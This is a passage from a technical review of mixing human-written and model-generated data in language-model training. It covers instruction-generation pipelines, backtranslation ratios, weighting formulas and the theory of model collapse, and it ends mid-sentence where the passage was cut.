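Training on selected self-generated answers, with a human share of zero, worked as well as training on human-written solutions. Adding answers from the original Gemma model helped even when half of them were wrong. The original model had been given extra attempts at the problems the tuned model had failed. On a programming task with only 374 training problems, the selected answers beat the human-written ones, 32.0% to 25.8%, but adding the original model's answers made little difference.

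The labeller in this work is weak, but GSM8K's answer key allows an exact check of the model's own answers. A request for a letter of condolence has no such key, so the results are strong evidence for selection in mathematics and code but much weaker evidence for other requests.

### Pipelines without human pairs

Several teams have used no human seed pairs. Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Instruct-SkillMix*, asked GPT-4-Turbo to list the topics that come up in requests to an assistant and the skills each topic needs. They then drew two skills at random and had the same model write a request that required both, and an answer to it. Combining critical thinking with literature, for instance, produced a request from an English teacher planning a unit on American novels. A set of 4,000 pairs cost less than $600.

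Llama-3-8B, tuned on those 4,000 pairs, scored 42.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers with a reference model's and scores are corrected for length. Meta's own tuned version of Llama-3-8B scored 22.9%. Kaur and colleagues also used a Claude model as the judge, and it too favored the pipeline's models, so GPT-4's bias toward its own style is probably not the whole explanation. They warn that their results overstate the models' quality, because a model can win half its comparisons and still give unsuitable answers too often for real use.

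The gains also stopped early. Mistral-7B scored 38.3% after 1,000 pairs, 36.2% after 2,000 and 36.7% after 4,000. According to Kaur and colleagues, a model tuned on 4,000 pairs wins almost half its comparisons with GPT-4 on new questions from the same pipeline, and then begins to overfit. By that point the student has learned most of what it can from this teacher and this kind of question.

Another of their experiments kept the generated share at 100% but replaced a fifth of the answers in 2,000 pairs with deliberately sloppy, unhelpful ones. Mistral's score dropped from 36.2% to 24.6%. Losing only a fifth of its wins would have left it at about 29%. In an earlier version of the dataset, which took its skills from existing instruction data, the same change cut the score from 31.6% to 0.8%. Feng and colleagues' theorem would treat 20% bad examples as harmless, since even without a filter the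 breakdown point is one half. But their classifier only has to output the more common label, whereas a language model learns to imitate the whole mixture, including the bad answers. For open-ended answers, a filter probably has to be much stricter than the theorem suggests.

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) generates instructions with chat models, without a list of skills or example questions. A chat model's input contains a marker that opens the user's turn. If the input stops right after this marker, the model writes a plausible user request, such as a question about what materials to use to build a nest. The researchers collected millions of these requests from two Llama-3 chat models and had the same models answer them.

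They compared several datasets by tuning Llama-3-8B on each, with these AlpacaEval 2 scores:

| Training data | Pairs or conversations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, using the 8B chat model | 100,000 | 7.2% |
| WildChat (real users talking to GPT models) | 652,000 | 14.6% |
| Magpie from the 8B chat model, unfiltered | 300,000 | 22.0% |
| The same, filtered | 300,000 | 22.7% |
| Magpie from the 70B chat model, unfiltered | 300,000 | 21.7% |
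| The same, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1% |
| Meta's own tuning of Llama-3-8B | over 10 million | 22.9% |

Filtering raised the score by less than one point in one case and about three in the other, with standard deviations of a little over one point. How the model generated its requests made far more difference. Self-Instruct and Magpie used the same 8B generator and scored 15 points apart before any filtering, though the Magpie set was also three times as large. These results fit a broad version of the case for selection, in which the developer controls quality at every step, starting with how the model generates requests. They do not especially favour filtering a finished pool.

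Magpie did worse at mathematics. Training on the filtered set from the 70B model gave a score of 47.9% on GSM8K, against 71.7% for Meta's version. Xu and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of reasoning problems in the data. Adding 150,000 generated problems in mathematics, code and reasoning raised the score to 63.1%, which closed most of the gap without any human-written pairs.

### "No human pairs" does not mean "no human data"

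Magpie's teacher models were trained on more than 10 million examples, and the requests they produce presumably reflect that training. Instruct-SkillMix depends on GPT-4-Turbo in the same way. These pipelines show that a developer can reuse human data that someone else has already paid for, but not how to build the first good assistant or add a preference that the teacher never learned.

*Cycle-Instruct* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses neither human-written instruction-response pairs nor a stronger teacher model. It splits a text collection into paragraphs and treats those with a question mark as questions and the rest as answers. A model cleans up the wording. One model then writes answers to the questions, and another learns to recover the original questions from those answers. The second model also writes questions for the answer paragraphs, and the first learns to recover the original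 answers from those questions. The training target is always text from the collection, so neither model learns to reproduce what the other generated.

To test this on Dolly, an instruction dataset, Shen and colleagues took 7,500 questions and 7,500 unrelated answers. Their method averaged 51.1% over four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 53.5% for training on the complete pairs and 47.1% without tuning. It needed no matched pairs, but it needed thousands of questions and answers that already looked like instruction data. On Open Assistant conversations and WikiHow articles, a filtered version beat full supervision by at most 0.3 points. However, GPT-4o mini had written the reference labels for the document data, so those comparisons are weak evidence about human-written pairs.

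Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) use human writing even more in *FineInstructions*. They turned about 18 million real queries, from sources such as search engines, forums and chat logs, into templates with blanks for the specifics. A model matches each template to a web document, fills in the blanks and takes the answer from the document. At least 80% of each answer must be text copied from the source, and another model discards pairs it rates below 4 out of 5. The method produced about 1.08 billion pairs from one large collection.

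Patel and colleagues used the pairs to train 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch, so their results concern pre-training and may not carry over to a short stage of tuning. Models trained on the pairs scored 33.0% on MixEval, a mixture of knowledge and reasoning questions. With the same source collection and number of tokens, the score was 24.0% for raw documents and 27.1% for question-and-answer pairs from an earlier generation method. People wrote most of the words in the answers, and real users' queries supplied the patterns for the instructions, although all of the billion pairs would usually be counted as generated.

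A count of human pairs misses all of this:

| Method | Human pairs in training | Where human judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 3,200 | The seed pairs, the grader tuned on them, and the web text |
| Amin and colleagues, correct answers only | None | The problems and the answer key |
| Kaur and colleagues | None | The data behind GPT-4-Turbo |
| Xu and colleagues | None | The data behind Llama-3's chat models |
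| Shen and colleagues | None | Existing questions and answers, without their pairing |
| Patel and colleagues | None | Users' queries and web documents |

The shares that developers publish have the same problem, and some developers don't publish them. Xu and colleagues note that the tuning data for models such as Llama-3's chat versions remain private even though anyone can download the models. Nemotron 3 Super's generated financial pairs all started from questions written by experts, so its large generated share and PLLuM's small one are less opposed than they look. Neither developer's figures show what would have happened with a different share.

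If human judgement can enter in so many ways, a developer has to decide where to use it. Checking an answer is usually quicker than writing one, but a decision to keep or discard carries at most one bit of information and is useless when every candidate is wrong. Human answers should be most useful on those prompts. Amin and colleagues' results offer some support for this. On GSM8K, the model scored 44.6% when the outside labeller was sent problems the model had failed, and 42.0% when the labeller was sent the same number of randomly chosen problems. On the programming task, random choice did slightly better, 33.4% to 32.8%.

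## The case for tuning or calculating the weight

Pooling 3,200 human seed pairs with 41,821 backtranslated ones gives the human pairs 7.1% of the weight, because 41,821 web passages happened to survive the filter. A stricter filter would raise that figure and a larger web crawl would lower it, whether or not the model improved. People who hold the third view would rather tune or calculate the weight than let the dataset sizes determine it.

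### Ratios in machine translation

Machine translation researchers faced this choice years before instruction tuning. They had far less human-translated text than ordinary text in the target language. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) used a model to translate ordinary target-language sentences back into the source language, then trained on the resulting pairs. As in instruction backtranslation, a model wrote only the input. For English to German, they mixed 4.2 million human pairs with 3.6 million backtranslated ones without distinguishing between them. This raised BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human reference translations, by about three points.

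They also tried a method that needed less compute, which replaced the missing source sentence with a placeholder. It helped a little at a ratio of one placeholder pair to one real pair, but with too many placeholder pairs the model "unlearned" its use of the source sentence.

Later teams varied the ratio of generated to human data. In *Investigating Backtranslation in Neural Machine Translation*, Poncelas, Shterionov and colleagues (2018) started with a million human German–English pairs and added backtranslated ones half a million at a time. BLEU rose from 22.8 to 24.4 at two backtranslated pairs per human pair, then fell to 24.1 at two and a half. They concluded that the generated data had begun to overpower the human data. However, training on human data alone also gave a slightly lower score when the set grew from 3 million to 3.5 million pairs, so part of the drop may be chance.

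Fadaee and Monz (2018), in *Back-Translation Sampling by Targeting Difficult Words in Neural Machine Translation*, found a much larger drop. They pooled 4.5 million human German–English pairs with increasing amounts of backtranslated text:

| Human to backtranslated | Human share | BLEU, averaged over four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 100% | 28.7 |
| 1:1 | 50% | 31.4 |
| 1:4 | 20% | 31.8 |
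| 1:10 | 9% | 24.9 |

At a ratio of 1:10, the generated data hurt more than it helped. All the models behaved alike early in training, and the 1:10 model did worse only later, as it fitted the noise in the backtranslated text.

These ratios may give too much weight to distilled or self-generated pairs, in which a model wrote the answer. When Fadaee and Monz added an equal amount of generated data to human English–German pairs, BLEU rose by an average of 2.7 points if a model had written the source sentences, but only 1.6 if it had written the translations.

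### Upsampling human translations

Adding generated pairs to a pool changes both the amount of data and the share written by humans. In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, Edunov and colleagues (2018) separated the two by upsampling. They kept the data fixed at about 5 million human English–German pairs and 24 million backtranslated ones, and varied how often training batches drew on the human pairs.

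The best upsampling rate depended on decoding, the way the backtranslation model chose its words. Greedy search, which takes the most probable word at each step, and beam search both produced data that needed a lot of upsampling to offset. Upsampling brought no benefit when the model sampled words at random according to their probabilities, or when words in the beam output were deleted, masked and shuffled.

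Edunov and colleagues think the beam output was too easy for the model to learn much from it. Training perplexity on the beam-search pairs fell below 2 after only five epochs. A separate language model trained on human text gave the beam output a perplexity of 72, slightly below the 75 it gave human sentences, and gave the sampled output 500. The sampled sentences were often wrong (one began with "Mr President", which was not in the original), but they still produced the better translation model, with an average BLEU of 33.5 against 31.8 for beam search and 31.0 for human data alone.

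So the less accurate generated data deserved more weight, which is evidence against weighting a source by its accuracy. That rule may still hold for answers, because the errors here were in the input, and a model trained on wrong answers learns to write them. Sampling also beat beam search only when the backtranslation model was competent. When the researchers cut the human data to 80,000 pairs, beam search did better.

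In their largest experiment, Edunov and colleagues used 226 million backtranslated sentences, about 44 for every human pair, and showed the model each human pair 16 times as often as each backtranslated one. That raised the human share of training examples from 2% to 27%. The model scored 35 BLEU on a standard test set, a record at the time. The ratio of backtranslated to human data in its datasets was far higher than the ratio at which Fadaee and Monz's model had failed. The two teams used different model architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of upsampling, but a large generated set evidently doesn't have to ruin a model.

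### Repeating a small human set

Too much upsampling can also make a model worse. In *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation*, a doctoral thesis, Kocmi (2020) had only 172,000 human Gujarati–English pairs and about twenty times as many backtranslated ones. Starting from a model already trained with one round of backtranslation, Kocmi trained on mixtures with different numbers of copies of the human set. Adding copies made the translations worse, even when the human data only matched the amount of generated data. The worst mixture had 160 copies, or about 88% human examples. Training on human pairs alone badly damaged the model.

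Kocmi's explanation, overfitting to the repeated sentences, is plausible, but the thesis doesn't test it separately. The Gujarati set was about 30 times smaller than the German one that Edunov and colleagues upsampled successfully. A set of 3,200 seed pairs is more than 50 times smaller than the Gujarati set, which is a reason to be wary of upsampling it thirteenfold, as would be needed to give it half the weight.

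### Calculating the weight for one round

The mean-estimation problem of Jain and colleagues shows why the best weight usually lies somewhere between pooling and human data alone. With n human examples in d dimensions, the human estimate has an expected squared error of d/n. The estimate from m generated examples has an error of D² + d/m, where D is again the distance between the two means. A weighted average of the two estimates has the error

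w² · d/n + (1 − w)² · (D² + d/m)

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = (D² + d/m) / (D² + d/m + d/n)

If D is zero, this reduces to n/(n + m), and pooling is optimal. If the sources differ at all, the best human weight is higher. Suppose D² equals d/n, the error of the human estimate. With 3,200 human and 41,821 generated examples, the best human weight is 0.52, which reduces the error to 52% of what human data alone would give, while pooling reduces it only to 93%.

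*Beyond Real Data* (2025) derives a related result from an upper bound on the error. If every example counts equally, the bound is lowest with either no generated data or an unlimited amount, depending on how the gap between the sources compares with the noise in the human data. Setting the weight separately avoids having to choose between these two extremes.

To use the formula, a developer needs to know D, which in practice means comparing the two sources on held-out human data. At that point, it may be simpler to try several weights and keep the best.

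### The golden ratio over many rounds

In recursive training, the gap between the sources is the error of the previous model, so it changes with the weights used in earlier rounds. He et al. worked out the best constant weight for the fresh-data regime, in which each round uses only n new human examples and the latest m generated ones.

For the mean of a distribution, the result takes only a few lines. Let E_t be the expected squared error after t rounds, measured as a multiple of the error from n human examples alone. The new human data contribute w². The generated data carry over the previous model's error, E_(t−1), and add their own sampling noise, which in these units is n/m, the size ratio k. The sources of error are independent, so they simply add up:

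E_t = w² + (1 − w)² · (E_(t−1) + k)

For any w above zero, each round shrinks the inherited error, and E_t settles at the level where E_t = E_(t−1). Solving for that level gives the limiting error factor:

C(w, k) = [w² + (1 − w)²k] / (2w − w²)

When the derivative with respect to w is zero, most of the terms cancel and leave w² = k(1 − w). The positive solution is

w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

Substituting k = w²/(1 − w) back into C gives C = w*, so the best weight equals the lowest error factor.

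With equal amounts of human and generated data, k is 1 and w* is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The long-run error is then 0.618 times the error from one batch of human data, compared with 0.667 times for pooling, so setting a weight brings a modest gain for the effort.

The gain grows as generated data come to outnumber human data. Pooling has a limiting factor of (k + 1)/(k + 2), which never falls below one half however much the model generates, whereas the factor at the best weight falls towards zero. For 3,200 human and 41,821 generated examples per round, k is 0.077 and the errors are:

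| Human weight | Error after 5 rounds | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (pooling) | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 0.24 (w*) | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1.00 (human data only) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These numbers illustrate the formula and do not predict how a language model would behave. They measure the error in estimating a mean. The calculation also assumes that the 41,821 examples are samples from the previous model, but people wrote the answers in the real backtranslated pairs.

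In the example, pooling gives human data too little weight, but a weight of 0.9 is worse because it discards most of what the previous model learned from earlier human batches. If every pair otherwise counts equally, a developer could reach a weight of 0.24 by showing each human pair about four times as often as a generated one.

He and colleagues proved that the same weight is best for a broad family of regression models and for estimating a whole distribution without assuming its shape, at least when the samples are large. For estimating the mean, they also proved that varying the weights of individual examples within a source cannot improve on using that one weight. Selecting among a source's examples cannot help either, because they are all equally informative in this model.

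In simulations with k = 1 and human weights from 0.2 to 0.8, the error was lowest at a weight near 0.62 for every type of model. The same was true on the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 records and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the regression test, though, the target was the same kind of model fitted to the full dataset, so the model being tested could match it.

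### Generated data as a memory of human data

Generated data help in this setup because they carry the only remaining information from earlier human data. A developer who could keep the old human examples would do better without any generated ones. Five batches of human data give an error of 1/5, or 0.20, which is below the 0.24 that the best weight approaches as the number of rounds grows. At k = 1, two batches are enough. He and colleagues acknowledge that the limit comes from discarding old data. They justify assuming that old data are discarded partly by citing privacy laws that let users demand that a company keep their data only for a limited time. Developers can normally keep their seed pairs, so the assumption fits instruction tuning poorly.

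Pooling works better when old data stay in the training set. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) studies a learner that adds its own output to its data in each round. Much as in Turgeman and Tirer's growing pool, equal weighting can reduce the error at the best possible rate if no more than half of the data are generated. But it doesn't generally give the most precise unbiased estimate, and the paper proves that it falls short when the generated share is large. So pooling may waste some data without being a serious mistake if human examples are plentiful.

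### Models with more parameters than examples

The models in He and colleagues' theory have few parameters and plenty of data, while a language model in instruction tuning has far more parameters than training pairs. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2026) brings the theory a step closer to practice by studying linear regression with more coefficients than examples, where many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly.

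In each round, every input gets a new human label and a label generated by the previous model, and the next model trains on the weighted average of the two. If training picks the smallest set of coefficients that fits perfectly, the long-run error is

σ² · C(w, 1) · V + B

where σ² is the noise in the labels, and V and B depend on the inputs and the true coefficients but not on w. The only factor that the weight can change is the one He and colleagues had found for k = 1, so the best human weight is again 0.618.

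The answer changes with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so pulls them towards zero. Garg and colleagues prove for several broad classes of problem that the best weight on human data is then between 0.5 and 1. It approaches 0.618 as the penalty vanishes and 1 as the penalty grows without limit. It is also higher when the signal is strong compared with the noise.

The penalty affects the best weight in two opposing ways. It distorts each model, and the next model inherits that distortion through the generated labels and adds its own, which is a reason to give human labels more weight. But the penalty also reduces the random error that a model passes on. If it removed all of that error, human and generated labels would be equally noisy, and weighting them equally would give the lowest variance. This is presumably why the best weight can be close to 0.5 in noisy problems.

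The minimum of one half is consistent with the weight of 0.24 above because the two results concern different amounts of data. Garg and colleagues' main setup has exactly one generated label for each human label, so k is always 1. In He and colleagues' formula, w* also stays at or above one half with up to two generated examples per human one. It falls to 0.24 only because there are 13 generated examples per human one in the backtranslation numbers, and averaging over that many removes most of their sampling noise. A developer with far more generated pairs than human ones therefore can't cite Garg and colleagues to justify giving human data at least half the weight.

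### How far the calculations apply

Both calculations require knowing which examples humans wrote. He and colleagues call this a key limitation, particularly for data collected from the web. It is a smaller problem for a developer who generated the pairs and can label them. Labels can also help in translation, where *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) reports that Caswell, Chelba and Grangier improved performance just by tagging the backtranslated pairs.

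The best weights also depend on new human data arriving in every round. Garg and colleagues analyzed the case where each round instead reuses the original human labels and combines them with labels from the latest model. If w is the weight on the human labels, the part of the error that depends on w is proportional to 1/(w(2 − w)), which is lowest at w = 1. Compared with using the human labels alone, this part of the error is 17% larger at a human weight of 0.618 and 33% larger with an even split. Under this theory, it is therefore best to leave out unfiltered self-generated data when the set of seed pairs is fixed.

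Yet Li and colleagues got much better results by adding selected backtranslated pairs to their fixed seed set. The theory doesn't cover their case, because the web passages contained information that the seed pairs lacked. New information may also explain why backtranslation works so well in machine translation, where each pair adds a new human-written sentence in the target language.

Finally, both papers assume a simple model that could represent the true distribution or linear relationship exactly, so the errors come from noise, limited data or a penalty of known strength. Language models also make systematic mistakes, and in the one-round formula a larger systematic gap D moves the best human weight closer to 1. Selecting which outputs to keep can shrink the gap and lower the weight again, so a developer who changes the filter or the generator would need to choose a new weight.

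A coarse search is enough. In the example with k = 0.077, any human weight from 0.2 to 0.3 gives a long-run error within 4% of the minimum. An experiment on images had a similarly flat optimum. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) trained models to count the branches of canola plants, using thirty different ratios of real to synthetic images. The best ratio, 1:7, cut the average counting error by 7.6% compared with real images alone. Results were nearly as good up to 1:18, but beyond about 1:22 they were worse than with real images alone. Trying four or five well-spaced ratios would probably have found most of the gain.

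## Does keeping the human data prevent collapse?

Whether keeping the human data prevents model collapse depends on the definition of collapse. Some theorists have proved that keeping every example from earlier rounds prevents it under one definition, and others have proved that any fixed share of generated data causes it under another, however many human examples come with it. Both groups work mainly with linear regression.

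### Ten generations of linear regression

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues fit a linear model with d coefficients to T human-labelled examples. The model then labels the same inputs, with random noise of variance σ² added to each label, and the next model learns from these noisy labels. The error is the expected squared gap between a model's predictions and the true relationship, which for the first model is σ²d/(T − d − 1).

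If each model trains only on labels from the previous model, it retains that model's error and adds as much new error as the first model had. The nth model therefore has n times the error of the first, as *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) showed.

Suppose instead that the labels accumulate. Model n − 1 already fits the average of the first n − 1 batches. Batch n consists of that model's own predictions plus new noise, and it makes up 1/n of the pool, so it moves the coefficients only 1/n as far as the noise would on its own. Squaring gives 1/n². As a multiple of the first model's error, the error of the nth model is therefore

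1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After ten generations this comes to 1.55, compared with 10 when each batch replaces the last. It never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

By the tenth generation the human share is 10%, and it keeps falling towards zero while the error barely grows. The error stays bounded because each new batch counts for less than the one before. But the generated labels don't reduce the error, since the human data alone would have given an error of 1.

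Kazdan and colleagues calculated how accumulation affects the Gaussian example. With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of its original value, whereas replacing the data reduces it to 37% after 100 generations. In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, Dey and Donoho (2024) extended the regression bound to exponential families, a class of statistical models that includes the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions. They assume large samples and inputs that come from a known distribution, but the second assumption fails for methods such as Self-Instruct.

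### When keeping everything costs too much

Accumulation helps partly because it makes the dataset larger. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a developer who discards all old data but generates n times as many examples for the nth model. The error, as a multiple of the first model's, is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which reaches 2.93 after ten generations and keeps growing slowly without limit. Faster data growth can keep the error bounded. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that doubling the dataset every round keeps the error of an estimated mean below twice that of the human data, even though no human data remain, but the tenth model would need 512 times as much data as the first.

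Accumulation itself is expensive, since the tenth model trains on ten times as much data. Kazdan and colleagues tested a cheaper rule, which keeps everything but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. In five settings, including instruction tuning with Gemma 2, the error on real data fell between those for replacement and full accumulation. It usually levelled off. For estimating a mean from large samples, the four rules give these errors, with the error from the human data alone counted as 1:

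| Training data for each model | 10th model | 100th model | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest generated batch | 10 | 100 | None |
| Latest generated batch, growing in proportion to n | 2.93 | 5.19 | None |
| Fixed-size random sample of everything | 2.65 | 2.90 | 2.93 |
| Everything | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

By the tenth generation, a fixed-size random sample contains only about a tenth of the human set. A developer who has only a few human-written pairs can include all of them in every sample, provided the developer knows which pairs they are.

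### Tests on small language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new collection of the same size, and a fresh model then trained either on that collection alone or on the original stories and all the generated collections so far. Loss on the original stories rose from generation to generation with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. Using a larger but fully generated dataset slowed the rise in loss without stopping it, much as the regression result would suggest.

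Two OpenAI models generated TinyStories, so this experiment uses no human-written text. It still tests whether keeping the original data preserves its content, but it can't show whether human writing has special value.

Accumulation worked less well for models that generated images of faces. Their error kept rising, though much more slowly than with replacement, and later faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if error stays bounded. Shumailov and colleagues define collapse as the loss of a distribution's tails, and the loss of glasses looks like an early case of that.

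### An error floor that more data does not remove

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, consider a single round of training on a pool of n examples, of which a share p is generated. They let c² stand for the average squared difference between the answers that the generator and people would give to the same input, leaving out random noise. When n is much larger than the number of coefficients d, the error is approximately

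σ²d/n + p²c²

The error in the pooled estimate of a mean had the same two parts, noise and bias. Adding more data in the same proportions reduces the noise but leaves the bias unchanged. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse, because beyond some point enlarging the dataset stops improving the model.

Their abstract gives 1% as an example of a generated share that can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* cites the result with a figure of 0.1%. The formula has no threshold, so any share above zero leaves a floor. At 1%, the floor is only c²/10,000. If σ² and c² are equal, it would take 10,000 examples per coefficient for the remaining noise to fall to that level. At the 93% generated share in the backtranslation numbers, the floor would matter from the start.

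Reweighting with a fixed human weight w still leaves a floor of (1 − w)²c², which disappears only as w approaches 1. But the one-round formula for the best weight moves w towards 1 as the human set grows, and with that weight, a mixture never has a larger expected error than human data alone. Strong model collapse is therefore an argument against using the same ratio at every scale, and a much weaker argument against using generated data at all.

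*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds the same floor when a model learns by stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method that language-model training is based on. Mixing the samples causes the floor, and a two-stage schedule removes it.

Dohmatob and colleagues also study repeated mixing, in which each new model generates the data for the next round and human examples keep a constant share. Each round multiplies the floor by p², where p is the generated share. After five rounds, less than 0.1% of the floor remains when p is 50%, and 48% remains when p is 93%.

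Their formula for repeated mixing with equal shares gives a long-run error two thirds that of using the human half alone. But in their experiment, repeated mixing did worse than the human half. Reusing the same human examples in every round might explain this, since Garg and colleagues' theory gives a 33% penalty for such reuse.

The evidence from language models is less clear-cut than the theory. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original stories and stories generated by another GPT-2 model. The original stories had also been written by a language model. Even moderate amounts of the GPT-2 stories slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, and observed this in small networks that recognise handwritten digits, but not in the GPT-2 models.

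### Bounded error and human-level error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error stays bounded over successive generations, starting from a fixed human set. Dohmatob and colleagues fix the generator and ask whether the error keeps falling as the dataset grows, as it would with human data alone. A method can keep the error bounded over generations even if the error stops falling as the dataset grows.

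Take a problem with ten coefficients and a noise variance of 1. Someone trains a generator on 1,000 human examples, which gives it a squared error of about 0.01, and never updates it. A developer then collects other human examples and adds an equal number from the generator:

| Human examples | Error with human data alone | Error after adding as many generated ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0075 |
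| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0026 |

With 1,000 human examples, the generated data help because they carry information from the human examples the generator was trained on. With 100,000 human examples, adding the generated data makes the error about 25 times as large. The error is always bounded, but it can't fall below 0.0025.

Accumulation has no such floor, because its generator is trained on the developer's own human data. If the initial human set is 100 times as large, the errors of all later models are about 100 times smaller, and the penalty is still at most π²/6.

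A developer with a fixed set of seed pairs can add only generated pairs, which raises the error floor towards c². Whether that is acceptable depends on how c² compares with the error from the seed pairs alone. If there are very few seed pairs, adding pairs from even a flawed generator may reduce the error.

### How small the human share can be

Turgeman and Tirer's Gaussian model eventually converges to the correct distribution with any human share above zero, if new human data arrive every round. Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, proved that a constant share of real data ensures convergence for transformers that learn from examples in their prompts. But the required share can depend on how a developer samples from the model.

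Many developers change the sampling temperature T. At temperature T, a model raises each output's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Temperatures below 1 make common outputs even more common.

Suppose that two answers are equally common in human data, but the model has drifted to 51% and 49%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 turns that one-point excess over half into about 1.4 points. More generally, a small excess x becomes x/T. If human examples, which have no excess, make up a share h of the next batch, the excess in the whole batch is

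(1 − h) · x/T

This is smaller than x only if h, the human share of each new batch, is greater than 1 − T, where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, the human share must therefore exceed 30% to reverse the drift, while at a temperature of 1 any share above zero is enough.

Keeping the original human data is not enough to prevent collapse in this example. If every later batch is generated at a temperature of 0.7, the excess over 50% grows 2.7-fold (from 51% to 52.7%) by the time the pool is ten times its original size, and it keeps growing. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves more generally that the model eventually loses all the information in the original dataset, even if a limited amount of outside data arrives each round. The process may be slow, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no rise in loss over a few generations of accumulating data,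 even at a temperature of 0.3.

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, looked for a human share that would guarantee stability with any number of possible outputs. Earlier work had measured the straight-line distance between probability distributions, which can be misleading when there are many outputs. Two distributions over 10,000 outputs can be only 0.02 apart even if they have no output in common. Marchi and colleagues used the Fisher–Rao distance instead:

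distance = arccos(Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two distributions give to output i. If the distributions have no output in common, the distance is π/2, its largest value. Using this measure, Marchi and colleagues proved that a model settles near a stable distribution if the ratio of human to generated examples in each new batch is high enough. The required ratio depends on the temperature and on the probabilities of the rarest outputs.

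Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can require far more human data than a model needs. For two equally common outputs, a temperature of 0.7 and perfect training, it requires about 11 human examples for every generated one, while the calculation above requires only 0.43. With ten equally common outputs, their required ratio rises to nearly 290 to one. They also suggest that the ratio would have to increase faster than n^2.5 to keep the error small as the number of outputs n grows. A language model has so many possible outputs that this would rule out generated data altogether.

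### One human example per round

News coverage of a 2026 paper in *Physical Review Letters* suggested that far less human data is needed. *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* (2026), an article on the French site Techno-Science.net, reported that a single human example in a vast amount of artificial data is enough to prevent collapse.

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), the preprint of that paper, studies exponential families in a loop that discards old data. Each model learns from M examples generated by the previous model and m examples from outside the loop. The "single example" is one outside example in every round. Preventing collapse here means that the model's parameters keep moving within a stable range and never freeze on a few outputs.

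When M is large, the long-run probability of a set of parameters is proportional to

exp(−2m · KL)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the one that supplies the outside examples. M does not appear in this expression, so a billion generated examples do no more harm than a million. This is a surprising result, but it does not make the model accurate. For the mean of a bell curve with variance σ², the formula gives a long-run squared error of σ²/(2m). With one human example per round, the model is only as accurate as an average of two human examples. After 1,000 rounds the developer would have collected 1,000 human examples, and their plain average would have a squared error 500 times smaller.

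Regularisation, which penalises extreme parameters, can sometimes prevent collapse without any outside data. It worked in one of the models Jangjoo and colleagues studied. For a Poisson distribution, the penalty they chose did not help, but adding outside examples did. According to Scientific Frontline's *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (2026), the published paper adds evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and the group hopes to test larger networks next.

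A model that is stable in this sense can still lose rare requests most of the time. Suppose again that one human request in 1,000 is in Welsh, and that one human request enters the loop per round. A Welsh request arrives about once every 1,000 rounds. When M is very large, the formula implies that the model gives Welsh a probability below one in a million in about 97% of rounds. Occasional bursts keep the long-run average at one in 1,000. Jangjoo and colleagues would say that this model has not collapsed, but in most rounds it has lost Welsh requests, the kind of rare case that Shumailov and colleagues' definition of collapse is about.

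With 1,000 human requests per round, about one would be in Welsh. The model's probability for Welsh would still vary, typically by about 70% of its correct value, but it would rarely come close to zero. This protection depends on the number of human examples per round, whatever their share of the data. A developer with a fixed human set can get similar protection by including the whole set in every round, but only for the kinds of request the set contains.

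## What happens in one round as the generated share rises

A large generated share can make a model worse in a single round, before any model learns from its own output. The earlier formula for estimating a mean from two weighted sources shows why. Take a single number to estimate, with n = 100 human examples and m = 1,000 generated ones. Let the variance of individual examples, σ², be 1, and let the generator's bias b, the distance between the two sources' averages, be 0.2:

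| Method | Human weight | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Human data alone | 1 | 0.010 |
| Pooling | 0.09 | 0.034 |
| Best weight | 0.80 | 0.008 |

Someone comparing a few dozen examples from each source would probably miss a bias of 0.2 standard deviations. Yet pooling the two sources more than triples the error, and 97% of the resulting error is bias. With a human weight of 0.80, the same generated data reduce the error by about a fifth.

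### Adding and replacing

An experimenter can raise the generated share by adding generated examples to a fixed human set, or by replacing human examples so that the total stays the same. Let p be the generated share, and let every example count equally. The errors are then

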